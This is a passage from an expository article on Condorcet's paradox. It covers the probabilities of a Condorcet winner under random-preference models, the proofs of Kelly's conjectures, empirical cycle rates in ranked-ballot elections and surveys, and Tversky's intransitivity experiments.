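Caizergues and colleagues worked out how fast the probabilities approach their limits. The leading correction is a multiple of 1/√N that depends on whether N is odd or even. For odd N it is zero, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly as 1/N, falling in the table above from 1.27 percentage points with 7 voters to 0.58 with 15. For even N, ties lower the probability of a Condorcet winner. With three alternatives, they lower it by about 1.2/√N, so 100 voters produce a winner about 80% of the time and 101 voters about 91%. Most of the cases without a winner among 100 voters are due to ties, and counting them as cycles would greatly exaggerate how often the paradox occurs.

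### More alternatives

With four or more alternatives, a cycle can exist below a Condorcet winner, so "no Condorcet winner" and "some cycle" have different probabilities. These are Harrison-Trainor's figures:

| Alternatives | No winner, 3 voters | No winner, 7 voters | No winner, many voters | Some cycle, many voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 26.0% |
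| 5 | 16.0% | 21.5% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 27.1% | 31.5% | – |
| 7 | 23.9% | 31.8% | 36.9% | – |
| 8 | 27.1% | 35.9% | 41.5% | – |
| 10 | – | – | 48.9% | – |

For any odd number of voters, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner is exactly twice as high with four alternatives as with three. Let P₂ be the probability that A beats both B and C, and P₃ the probability that A beats B, C and D. Reversing every ranking turns wins into losses, so A also loses to all three with probability P₃. By inclusion-exclusion, that probability equals 1 − 3/2 + 3P₂ − P₃, so 4P₃ = 6P₂ − 1. The probability of a winner is 3P₂ with three alternatives and 4P₃ with four, so the probability of no winner with four is 1 − 4P₃ = 2(1 − 3P₂).

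The last column is harder to calculate, because a full ranking of four alternatives involves six margins at once. William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn found a shortcut in 1978. If A and B both beat C and D, the majorities form a ranking regardless of who wins between A and B or between C and D. Every ranking has one top pair, and there are six possible top pairs. The probability of a ranking is therefore six times the probability that A and B both beat C and D, which involves only four margins and has an exact formula.

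No such shortcut is known for five alternatives, so Harrison-Trainor integrated numerically. Each of the 120 rankings has a probability of 0.44%. Each tournament in which every alternative wins exactly two contests has a probability of 0.006%, about 76 times less. Harrison-Trainor conjectures that one tournament is more likely than another if the squares of its alternatives' numbers of wins have a larger sum. The conjecture holds for up to five alternatives.

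### A formula from random scores

For odd N, one integral gives the probability of a Condorcet winner for any number of alternatives:

P(n, N) = n ∫ W(u)ⁿ⁻¹ du,

where u = (u₁, …, u_N) ranges over all lists of N numbers between 0 and 1. Kim and Shin (2026), in *Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates*, prove it as follows.

Suppose each voter gives every alternative a random score between 0 and 1 and ranks the alternatives by score. All rankings are then equally likely, as the model requires. Let A's scores from the N voters be u₁, …, u_N. Voter i prefers A to a given rival if the rival's score is below uᵢ, which happens with probability uᵢ. The probability W(u) that A beats this rival is the probability that more than half of N coins land heads, where coin i lands heads with probability uᵢ.

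The other alternatives get their scores independently, so once A's scores are fixed, A's results against different rivals are independent, and A beats all n − 1 of them with probability W(u)ⁿ⁻¹. The integral averages this probability over A's possible scores, and the factor n accounts for the fact that any alternative could be the winner.

For example, if three voters give A scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, A beats any particular rival with probability 66.6%. The probability that A beats every rival is 44% with two rivals and less than 3% with nine.

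For very large N, the formula reduces to an integral over a single variable:

P(n, ∞) = (n/√π) ∫ exp(−t²) Φ(t)ⁿ⁻¹ dt.

Here t measures how far A's scores are above average overall, and Φ(t), the standard normal distribution function, is the resulting probability that A beats one rival. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari used this version to prove that, in the limit of many voters, each extra alternative makes a Condorcet winner less likely.

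### Kelly's two conjectures

In 1974 the economist Jerry Kelly conjectured that a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as either the number of voters or the number of alternatives grows. Fishburn, Gehrlein and Maskin later proved several special cases. In October 2026 Kim and Shin proved both conjectures for every odd number of voters. They showed that adding two voters always lowers the probability if there are at least three alternatives, and that adding an alternative always lowers it if there are at least three voters.

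The proof of the result about alternatives sets one voter aside. The other N − 1 voters are even in number, so they can tie. Let w be the probability that A beats a rival among them, and τ the probability of a tie. The voter set aside, who gives A a score of v, affects the outcome only if the others tie, so the probability that A beats the rival among all N voters is W = w + τv.

The drop in probability from n to n + 1 alternatives is the integral of nWⁿ⁻¹ − (n + 1)Wⁿ, which is the derivative of g(W) = Wⁿ(1 − W). Integrating over v gives [g(w + τ) − g(w)]/τ. Replacing every score uᵢ by 1 − uᵢ exchanges wins and losses, so it turns w + τ, the probability that A does not lose, into 1 − w. The drop is therefore the average of

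[g(1 − w) − g(w)]/τ

over the scores of the N − 1 voters. This is positive when w is below 1/2 and negative when w is above it. But w counts only outright wins and leaves out ties, so values below 1/2 carry more weight than the matching values above it. The average is therefore positive.

The proof about voters starts with N + 1 voters, again an even number, and either removes one to leave N or adds one to make N + 2. In both cases, the probability that A beats a rival is w plus some fraction of τ. Removing a voter turns a tie into a win for A if that voter was against A, so the fraction is the probability that the voter was against A, given a tie. If we add a voter, the fraction is the new voter's score. Both fractions average 1/2, so the number of voters makes no difference when A has only one rival. With more rivals, the formula also involves squares and higher powers of the fractions.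 Kim and Shin show that, with the right weights, these powers are larger on average when a voter is removed, so the smaller electorate is more likely to have a winner.

The method relies on the difference between electorates with an odd number of voters, which cannot tie, and those with an even number, which can. It does not settle comparisons between even electorates.

### Few voters, many alternatives

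A small group choosing from a long list, such as friends looking for a holiday rental, will rarely have a Condorcet winner if everyone ranks the options at random. Robert May proved in 1971 that, for any fixed odd number of voters from three upwards, the probability tends to zero as n grows. He found the rate only for three voters. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives*, found it for every odd N. The probability is approximately a constant times

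n^(−(N−1)/(N+1)).

When the number of alternatives, n, is large, the probability of a Condorcet winner is roughly proportional to 1/√n for three voters, n^(−2/3) for five and n^(−3/4) for seven. For three voters the constant of proportionality is about 2.78, so with 10,000 alternatives the probability of a winner is about 2.8%.

The integral formula shows where the exponent comes from. Let k = (N + 1)/2 be the size of a bare majority. With n rivals, A has a reasonable chance of beating them all only if the probability of losing to each one is about 1/n or less. A rival beats A when at least k voters give it a higher score than A. If all of A's scores are within a small distance d of 1, the probability of this is about dᵏ, so d has to be about n^(−1/k). The probability that all N scores are that close to 1 is about n^(−N/k). Any of the n alternatives could have such scores, so multiplying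 by n gives n^(1−N/k), which is Sauermann's rate.

If both numbers grow, the result could depend on which grows faster. Pittel (2025), in *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner for Uniformly Random and Independent Voter Preferences*, considers electorates in which N is much larger than n⁴, and shows that the probability of a winner is at most of the order of

√(log n) · log log n / n + n²/√N.

The first term is an upper bound on the probability in an infinite electorate, and the second accounts for N being finite. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari's bound for infinite electorates shrinks only about as fast as 1/√n, so Pittel's is considerably stronger. With 100 alternatives, the condition on N requires far more than 100 million voters. Pittel asks whether the proof would work with fewer voters.

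### When every division of the voters is equally likely

The impartial anonymous culture makes every division of the N voters among the n! rankings equally likely. Three voters can be divided among six rankings in 56 ways. Two of these produce a cycle, so the probability of a cycle is 2/56, or 3.6%, compared with 5.6% under the impartial culture. The impartial culture weights each division by the number of ways to assign its rankings to individual voters, which for three voters is six if their rankings all differ and one if they are all the same.

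As N grows, the probability of a cycle approaches 1/16, which we can calculate as a ratio of volumes. Let a, b and c be the fractions of voters who rank ABC, BCA and CAB, and d, e and f the fractions who rank ACB, BAC and CBA. These six numbers are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they form a five-dimensional simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. Under the model, every point in this simplex is equally likely when N is large.

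A beats B, B beats C and C beats A if the opponents of each result are fewer than half. The amounts by which they fall short of half,

- r = 1/2 − (b + e + f), for A over B,
- s = 1/2 − (c + d + f), for B over C,
- t = 1/2 − (a + d + e), for C over A,

must therefore all be positive. Adding them up gives r + s + t + d + e + f = 1/2. Conversely, any six nonnegative numbers r, s, t, d, e and f with this sum give a possible electorate, because a = r + s + f, b = s + t + d and c = r + t + e cannot be negative. The cyclic region is therefore the same simplex at half the size, apart from a change of coordinates that preserves volume. In five dimensions, halving the size divides the volume by 2⁵ = 32. The two directions of the cycle together take up 2/32 = 1/16.

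The same substitution gives exact counts for smaller electorates. With an odd number of voters, each margin around the cycle is at least 1, and the number of cyclic divisions is twice the number of ways to distribute (N − 3)/2 identical objects among six boxes. For 11 voters, 2 × 126 = 252 of the 4,368 divisions are cyclic, or 5.8%.

Cycles take up 1/16 of the volume of the linear ordering polytope for three alternatives. This equals their probability under the impartial anonymous culture, even though that distribution favours points near the polytope's centre. Both the uniform distribution and the impartial anonymous culture divide the probability equally among the eight regions between the centre and a triangular face, and within each region the density is constant across any layer parallel to the face. The cycles in one direction fill the part of one region between the centre and the middle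 quarter of its face, so they have probability 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, and the two directions together have probability 1/16.

For four alternatives, the simplex has 23 dimensions, and the calculation requires a computer. Bruns, Ichim and Söger (2017), in *Computations of Volumes and Ehrhart Series in Four Candidates Elections*, used their program Normaliz to find the exact volumes. The probability of no Condorcet winner is 331/2048, or 16.2%, which Gehrlein had already calculated. Bruns and colleagues appear to have been the first to find the probabilities of all four types of tournament. In the table, the column for the impartial culture comes from Harrison-Trainor, and the last column gives the probabilities if all 64 tournaments were equally likely.

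| Majorities among four alternatives | Impartial anonymous culture | Impartial culture | Equally likely tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ranking | 75.98% | 73.95% | 37.5% |
| A winner above a three-way cycle | 7.85% | 8.50% | 12.5% |
| A three-way cycle above a loser | 7.85% | 8.50% | 12.5% |
| A cycle through all four | 8.31% | 9.05% | 37.5% |

The two middle rows match because reversing every ranking turns one type into the other. As a check, Bruns and colleagues calculated the volume for the four-way cycle separately and got the same value as they had by subtraction. They also derived formulas for any number of voters. For three voters, 256 of the 2,600 possible divisions (9.8%) have no Condorcet winner, compared with 11.1% under the impartial culture.

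### Is the impartial culture the worst case?

Many authors have treated the impartial culture as an upper limit on how often cycles could occur. Gehrlein argued that cycles should be most likely when preferences are closest to balanced on every pair. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman proved a version of this claim in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (2003). Sauermann writes that Gehrlein's version is false. Both results are correct and compatible, since they apply to different sets of populations.

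Tsetlin and colleagues consider N voters drawn at random from a large population with a fixed distribution of rankings. They assume that the population's own majorities are transitive, counting a tie as a weak preference in both directions. They prove that, for three alternatives and very large N, no such population makes a cycle more likely than the impartial culture does.

The first step is to show that cycles disappear in large samples unless the population is tied on all three pairs. Suppose more than half of the population prefers A to B. A large sample will almost certainly have the same majority, so the only cycle left is the one in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the population's majorities are transitive, then most people prefer C to B or A to C. A large sample will almost certainly reproduce that majority too, which rules out this cycle.

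Among populations that are tied on all three pairs, the correlations between the margins determine the probability of a cycle. If everyone has a strict ranking, the three correlations around the cycle always sum to −1. A population split evenly between ABC and CBA has correlations of 1, −1 and −1, and produces no cycles. A cycle is most likely, at 8.77%, when all three correlations are −1/3, as in the impartial culture. Tsetlin and colleagues prove that this is still the maximum if voters may be indifferent between some alternatives.

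This weakens an argument by Bradford Jones and colleagues, who simulated 1,000,001 voters and found that allowing indifference reduced the probability of a cycle from 8.8% to 5.6%. They took this as a sign that more realistic preferences explain why observed cycles are rare. But any departure from the impartial culture, realistic or not, reduces the probability as long as the population's majorities remain transitive.

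Sauermann drops that condition and finds that a Condorcet winner is least likely when the population is split equally among the n rankings that follow a cycle, each starting one place later than the last. For three alternatives, these rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari had earlier stated the same minimum, including for even N.

The proof begins with a lower bound on the probability of a Condorcet winner that applies to every population. An alternative that more than half of the voters rank first is always the Condorcet winner. If the population's first choices are evenly spread across the n alternatives, each voter ranks a given alternative first with probability 1/n, and the chance that it has a majority is the probability that more than N/2 of the N voters do so. Uneven first choices only make a first-place majority for some alternative more likely. The bound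 is exact for the cyclic population, where an alternative can win only with a first-place majority, because every voter who does not rank it first prefers the alternative just before it in the cycle.

With three voters and three alternatives, the cyclic population has no winner with probability 2/9 (22%), which is four times the probability under the impartial culture. With 101 voters, it has a winner with probability below 0.1%. For a fixed odd number of voters N and a large number of alternatives n, the probability of a winner falls as n^(−(N−1)/2). For five voters, this is of order 1/n², compared with n^(−2/3) under the impartial culture.

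This population is not balanced on every pair. With three alternatives, each majority in its cycle is two thirds, and a large sample simply reproduces the cycle. Tsetlin and colleagues had excluded such populations for exactly this reason. For three alternatives and a very large sample, the main cases are:

| Population | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|
| Transitive majorities, with at least one pair not tied | 0 |
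| All pairs tied, half ABC and half CBA | 0 |
| All pairs tied, all six rankings equally common | 8.77% |
| Equal thirds of ABC, BCA and CAB | 100% |

Even among populations whose majority preferences are transitive, the impartial culture makes a cycle most likely only in the limit, as the number of voters grows. Tsetlin and colleagues describe a population in which slightly more than half rank ABC and the rest split evenly between BCA and CAB. If 50.2% rank ABC, then 75.1% prefer A to B, 75.1% prefer B to C, and 49.8% prefer C to A, so the population's majorities give the ranking ABC. But in a sample of 1,001 voters, C beats A about 45% of the time, and nearly all of those samples have a cycle. In a sample of 1,000,001, the probability of a cycle falls to about 0.003%.

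The impartial anonymous culture also allows cyclic populations. It is equivalent to choosing the fraction of the population with each ranking at random, with all combinations equally likely, and then drawing the voters from that population. In large electorates, its 6.25% probability of a cycle is therefore the probability of choosing a cyclic population. Under the impartial culture, the population is exactly tied, and cycles come from chance differences between the sample and the population. Other ways of choosing the population can produce more cycles than the impartial culture. For example, the maximal culture, which draws the number of voters with each ranking independently from a uniform distribution, gives a probability of at least 11/120, or 9.2%.

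For more than three alternatives, Tsetlin and colleagues conjecture that the impartial culture still makes a cycle most likely in large samples from populations with transitive majorities. They argue that a cycle should be most likely overall when it is most likely within every set of three alternatives, but they thought a rigorous proof was out of reach.

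## Cycles in elections and surveys

Majority cycles are rare in large elections. In the biggest collections of ranked ballots, at most 1.3% of political elections lack a Condorcet winner, and the best-documented cycles were nearly three-way ties. Cycles are more common in small groups. Some older reports of cycles rely on guesses about voters' preferences.

The highest well-known estimate of how often cycles occur is 9.4%. It comes from Van Deemen (2014), *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, which reviewed several dozen studies and counted 25 cycles in 265 elections. This is close to the 8.8% that the impartial culture gives for three alternatives, but the agreement means little. The literature probably overrepresents cycles, because a researcher who finds an ordinary Condorcet winner often has nothing to publish. It also mixes small groups with large electorates. Van Deemen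 concluded that the practical importance of the paradox was still unsettled.

### A reconstructed cycle in Congress

Legislators usually vote on only some pairs of alternatives, so historians have to infer the other preferences. One example is the Wilmot Proviso, which the political scientist William Riker analysed in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). In August 1846 President Polk asked Congress for two million dollars to negotiate peace with Mexico. David Wilmot, a Pennsylvania congressman, proposed an amendment banning slavery in any territory gained from Mexico. The House of Representatives then had three alternatives: the money with the ban, the money without it, and no bill.

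In Riker's reconstruction, one majority preferred the money with the ban to the money without it, another preferred the money without the ban to no bill, and a third preferred no bill to the money with the ban. But the House adopted the ban and then passed the amended bill. If those votes reflected what the members wanted, the money with the ban beat both alternatives and was the Condorcet winner. Riker's cycle therefore existed only if some members voted for a bill they liked less than no bill.

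That is possible, since legislators sometimes vote strategically, but the evidence for the cycle then depends on a judgement about their motives, which we cannot confirm from the recorded votes. The political theorist Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that the supposed cycles, including this one, came from mistaken assumptions about preferences.

### Collections of ranked ballots

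Ranked ballots record preferences directly, and researchers can check every election in a collection instead of selecting unusual ones. In *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections*, Tideman and Plassmann (2012) used 84 elections from the records of Britain's Electoral Reform Society. They extracted 883 sets of three candidates, each ranked by between 350 and 1,957 voters. About six of the sets (0.7%) were cyclic, compared with about 77 expected under the impartial culture.

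This rate is per set of three candidates, not per election. An election with five candidates contains ten such sets, and one of them can form a cycle even when another candidate is the Condorcet winner. Most later studies instead count elections without a Condorcet winner.

*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) found one election without a Condorcet winner among 182, though its database is also cited as having 189 elections. The database leaves out every election in which a candidate won a majority of first-place votes, because such a candidate is always the Condorcet winner and the problems being studied cannot occur. Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that at least 100 elections were left out for this reason, so the rate among all American ranked elections in the period would be below 0.4%.

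The largest collections come from *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026). The averages for the online polls include only polls with a Condorcet winner.

| Collection | Elections | Average candidates | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils, mostly 2012–2022 | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
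| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

The American collections overlap, so they are not independent confirmation of one another. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 452 single-seat political elections (99.6%). The two exceptions are probably the same two that Todd and Volić found. Calia and colleagues also found no Condorcet winner in three of 69 elections with smaller electorates, mostly in trade unions, and in two of 77 votes for baseball awards.

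Scottish wards have more candidates and far fewer voters than the American elections, and both differences make it more likely that no Condorcet winner exists. In two of the fourteen wards without a Condorcet winner, Todd and Volić report a tie under a standard tie-breaking method, which suggests a tied pair rather than a cycle. Without those two wards, the rate is 1.1%.

One of the other twelve is West Garioch, a ward in Aberdeenshire where eight candidates competed for three seats in 2022. Moray Grant, Sam Payne and Hazel Smith each beat the other five candidates but formed a cycle among themselves. Todd and Volić's figures imply that Grant lost one contest by 9 votes, Smith one by 14 and Payne one by 70, with about 4,240 people voting. All three won seats, so the cycle did not affect who was elected.

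The online polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website for ranked polls. Its operator, Andrew Myers, had earlier analysed 10,354 non-political polls. He found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Todd and Volić's 26.4% is higher partly because a tie can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner, and ties are common when few people vote.

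Under the impartial culture, cycles become more likely as the number of voters grows, but in Myers's figures they become less common. We would expect this if each poll sampled a population with a clear majority ranking, because larger samples reproduce that ranking more reliably. Poll size may not be the whole explanation, though, since large polls may also differ from small ones in their subjects or number of options.

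### Minneapolis, Oakland and Prahran

The one election without a Condorcet winner in Graham-Squire and McCune's database is the 2021 race for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council. The city uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to their next choices. After two of the five candidates had gone, 8,915 ballots still ranked Yusra Arab, Cam Gordon or Robin Worlobah. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, give the following counts:

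| First choice | Arab second | Gordon second | Worlobah second | No second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | – | 908 | 756 | 1,572 |
| Gordon | 801 | – | 1,177 | 822 |
| Worlobah | 1,088 | 1,299 | – | 492 |

To compare Arab with Gordon, we add the 3,236 ballots with Arab first to the 1,088 with Worlobah first and Arab second. Arab beats Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099. The 492 ballots that rank only Worlobah count for neither. In the same way, Gordon beats Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beats Arab by 4,056 to 4,037.

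The margins are therefore 225, 73 and 19. In an impartial culture with 8,915 voters, a typical margin is about 94, so these majorities are about as narrow as random rankings would produce. If ten voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked them in the opposite order, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. Worlobah officially won because Gordon had the fewest first-place votes of the three and was eliminated before the final count.

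*Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune 2023) documents the second American cycle, in a school board race with three candidates. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322. Graham-Squire and McCune's count of one cycle excludes this election because their data for Oakland stop at 2020. Todd and Volić's collection includes both elections, and both cycles appear there with slightly different margins.

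Because of the cycle, a small counting error in Oakland changed the winner. The software ignored 235 ballots whose first choice was blank or a write-in candidate. In the correct count, Manigo had 37 fewer first-place votes than Hutchinson and was eliminated first, and Hutchinson then beat Resnick. In the faulty count, Hutchinson was eliminated first and Resnick beat Manigo. Resnick took office before officials found the mistake, and later resigned.

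In a separate study of American elections, McCune and McCune found two New York City council primaries in 2021 that had a Condorcet winner but also a cycle among the losing candidates.

The Australian seat of Prahran may have had a cycle in the 2014 Victorian state election. The Greens candidate beat the Liberal by fewer than 300 votes, and the Liberal would have beaten Labor by 25. Nobody counted the third pairing, Greens against Labor, but Labor probably had the majority because Liberal voters elsewhere tended to prefer Labor to the Greens. That would complete the cycle. Todd and Volić's Australian data begin in 2015, so their count of zero cycles does not conflict with this.

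### Ballots that leave candidates out

Many voters do not rank every candidate. In the 430 single-seat elections where Calia and colleagues measured this, 41.8% of voters ranked only one. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) examines almost 5.5 million Scottish ballots, of which about 14% rank only one candidate and 13% are complete.

Ballots that rank only one candidate make cycles less likely. Suppose a voter ranks A and leaves out B and C. This adds 1 to the margin of A over B, subtracts 1 from the margin of C over A, and leaves the margin of B over C unchanged. These changes sum to zero around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, so in Zwicker's terms the ballot has no cyclic part. If everyone voted this way, the candidate with the most votes would beat each of the others. In some elections, the ballots may therefore produce a Condorcet winner only because voters did not record their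 full preferences.

Incomplete ballots can also make a cycle look more certain than it is. In Minneapolis, 822 ballots ranked Gordon but neither Arab nor Worlobah, who were 19 votes apart. If 421 of those voters preferred Arab and the rest preferred Worlobah, Arab was the true Condorcet winner. Some of them may have wanted to rank more candidates, since Minneapolis let voters list only three of the five. McCune calls the Oakland cycle "cleaner" because voters there could rank all three candidates. But 3,740 of them ranked only Resnick, and Hutchinson would have beaten Manigo if just over half of that group had ranked Hutchinson above Manigo.

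One way to fill the gaps is to assume that voters who stopped early had the same preferences as others with the same first choice. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) compares results from actual ballots with results from ballots completed proportionally. Applying this idea to the two American cycles gives the following margins:

| Contest | No preference recorded | Margin on actual ballots | Margin after completion |
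|---|---|---|---|
| Arab over Gordon | 492 | 225 | 182 |
| Gordon over Worlobah | 1,572 | 73 | 217 |
| Worlobah over Arab | 822 | 19 | 175 |
| Hutchinson over Resnick | 1,846 | 256 | 851 |
| Resnick over Manigo | 2,327 | 599 | 115 |
| Manigo over Hutchinson | 3,740 | 48 | 99 |

Both cycles remain, and the Minneapolis one becomes more secure. Among Gordon's supporters who chose between the other two, about 60% preferred Worlobah, so completing the ballots widens Worlobah's narrow lead over Arab. But the assumption is hard to check. People who rank only one candidate may care or know less about the others than people who rank all three.

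### Ratings in place of rankings

Surveys provide data on elections in which voters don't rank the candidates. Researchers typically ask people to rate each party or politician on a scale, then turn the ratings into rankings. Tideman and Plassmann did this with American National Election Studies surveys from 1970 to 2004. About 0.4% of the resulting three-candidate elections, each with 759 to 2,521 respondents, were cyclic.

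*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses ratings from surveys after 253 national elections (212 parliamentary and 41 presidential) in 59 countries. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. A cycle left only one election without a Condorcet winner, the 2011 presidential election in Peru. Only five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates (0.06%) were cyclic, including cycles below a Condorcet winner.

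The Peruvian cycle disappears when respondents are weighted, and Alejandro Toledo becomes the Condorcet winner. The survey organisers supply these weights to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Barbaro and Kurella also redrew the respondents at random 10,000 times (bootstrapping) and found no cycles in the weighted samples. Weighting can also produce cycles, as it did in 11.4% of the redrawn samples for Croatia's 2007 election.

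A respondent who rates two parties equally may still slightly prefer one. Barbaro and Kurella treated equal ratings as indifference, then tested this choice by adding a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating. The noise breaks ties but can also reverse a one-point difference. They first ranked unrated parties last, then tried giving each one its median rating from the other respondents. Neither test made cycles common, although the treatment of missing ratings sometimes changed which party was the Condorcet winner.

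The ratings suggest why cycles are so rare. Respondents generally gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on the left–right scale. In a comparison of three Dutch parties in 2017, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences, and fewer than 20% ranked the centrist party, D66, last. However, Barbaro and Kurella needed two or three dimensions to describe the ratings in 83% of the elections. Single-peakedness on one line therefore cannot fully explain why cycles are rare, but enough voters have preferences close to single-peaked to make cycles unlikely.

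Other kinds of data require stronger assumptions. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* reconstructs rankings from ballots on which voters marked only the candidates they approved of. In six of seven elections, the reconstructed majorities were transitive. But an approval ballot does not show how a voter would order the approved candidates, so that result depends partly on the model used to infer the order.

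Asking directly about pairs avoids this problem, but a person's answers then need not form a ranking. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a cycle in a Danish poll that used pairwise questions about who should be prime minister. A cycle in the totals of such a poll could come partly from people whose own answers were inconsistent, which would not be an example of Condorcet's paradox.

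### Samples and populations

The Minneapolis ballots certainly contain a cycle, because a complete count has no sampling error. A survey sample can contain a cycle that is absent from the population, or miss one that is present. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* (2002) studies how likely a sample's majority preferences are to match those of the whole population.

Tsetlin and colleagues give an example of the first kind of error, in which a population has no cycle but its samples often do. The Minneapolis figures can illustrate the second. If a very large population had the same proportions of each ballot as Ward 2, its majorities would form a cycle, but by a normal approximation only about 43% of random samples of 8,915 people would contain that cycle. In nearly all the others, at least one of the two narrower majorities would be reversed.

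This limits what Barbaro and Kurella's results can rule out. Their surveys average about 1,730 respondents, which gives a typical sampling error of 1.2 percentage points in a majority share. All three majorities in Minneapolis were within about 1.3 points of 50%. A survey would often miss a cycle that narrow, and bootstrapping would classify it as uncertain even if it appeared. The surveys are much better evidence against cycles with large majorities, which sampling error would probably not have hidden in all 253 surveys.

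Close results do not necessarily make a cycle likely. Among the 938 Dutch respondents in 2017, D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks. Reversing the first two results but not the third would create a cycle. But someone who ranks GroenLinks first, D66 second and the VVD last helps GroenLinks beat the VVD while adding to D66's lead over the VVD. Only 50 respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, which is the one ranking that helps reverse both results. Random changes in the sample therefore tend to push the two margins in opposite directions.

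### Spatial models fitted to ballots

Tideman and Plassmann compared twelve models of how voters form rankings with data from actual elections. A spatial model, in which voters prefer candidates closer to their own position, fitted best. Its estimated probability of a cycle among three candidates falls quickly as the electorate grows:

| Voters | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |
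| 10,000 | 0.06% |

A cycle is roughly ten times less likely with ten times as many voters. We can see why by considering three candidates and a population spread symmetrically around a centre. The candidate nearer the centre wins each pairwise contest in the population, so there is no cycle. A sample can produce one by reversing only the result between the nearest and furthest candidates, or by reversing the other two results but not that one. Either is likely only if all three candidates are almost equally far from the centre, so two differences in distance must be small at once. With N voters in the sample, sampling error shrinks as 1/√N, so the chance that both differences are small enough shrinks as 1/N.

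The model gives 0.5% for 1,000 voters, close to the 0.7% in the Electoral Reform Society data, where electorates were of similar size. Tideman and Plassmann chose the model for its fit to real votes, so this agreement is not an independent test. The Scottish elections offer a rougher check. With 5,000 voters, the same pattern implies a probability of about 0.1% for each set of three candidates. A ward with seven candidates has 35 such sets, so 100 wards of this size should have about 3.5 cyclic sets. Only cycles at the top leave a ward without a Condorcet winner, so the observed rate of 1.1% to 1.3% of wards without one is plausible.

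Plassmann and Tideman (2014) later estimated how often other voting paradoxes occur by simulating elections that resemble real ones, in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* Such estimates are only as accurate as the resemblance is close, so a model with a symmetric population cannot show how often real populations are cyclic.

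## Experiments that test individual choices against the polytope

The linear ordering polytope also applies to one person who chooses repeatedly between the same pairs of options, the setting that Block and Marschak studied. Each occasion corresponds to a voter, and p(A,B) is the fraction of occasions on which the person picks A over B. If the person always chooses by a ranking, even one that changes, these frequencies must lie in the polytope. Psychologists therefore use this "binary choice polytope" to test whether people's preferences are transitive.

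Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who offers an adviser two meeting places at a time. The adviser always picks the nearer place, and teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. The places are the alumni center (A), the library (B) and the coffee shop (C). From nearest to farthest, they rank ABC from one building, BCA from another and CAB from the third. The adviser therefore picks A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, a pattern that looks irrational.

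Another adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices violate the triangle inequality, even though they look more orderly. Given the first two percentages, the inequality holds only if the adviser picks A over C at least 80% of the time.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for intransitive preferences comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. Tversky used five gambles, each offering a smaller prize at slightly better odds than the last. In 2007 dollars, they ran from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Someone who ignores small differences in odds will choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles. The same person may notice the larger difference in odds between the first and last gambles and choose the safer one, which completes a cycle. Psychologists call this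 kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

Tversky selected the eight of 18 volunteers who had seemed most prone to intransitive choices in a preliminary session. Each chose between the two gambles in each of ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Tversky took a person to prefer A to B if the person chose A more than half the time. Preferences in this sense are transitive if they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that anyone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Some participants violated this condition, and Tversky concluded that their preferences were intransitive.

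### Why the conclusion does not follow

Suppose one person replaces the 11 voters of the earlier example and chooses on 11 occasions, with the ranking ABC on five, BCA on four and CAB on two. They choose A over B 64% of the time, B over C 82% of the time and C over A 55% of the time. These frequencies violate weak stochastic transitivity, although they lie in the polytope and the person had a transitive ranking every time.

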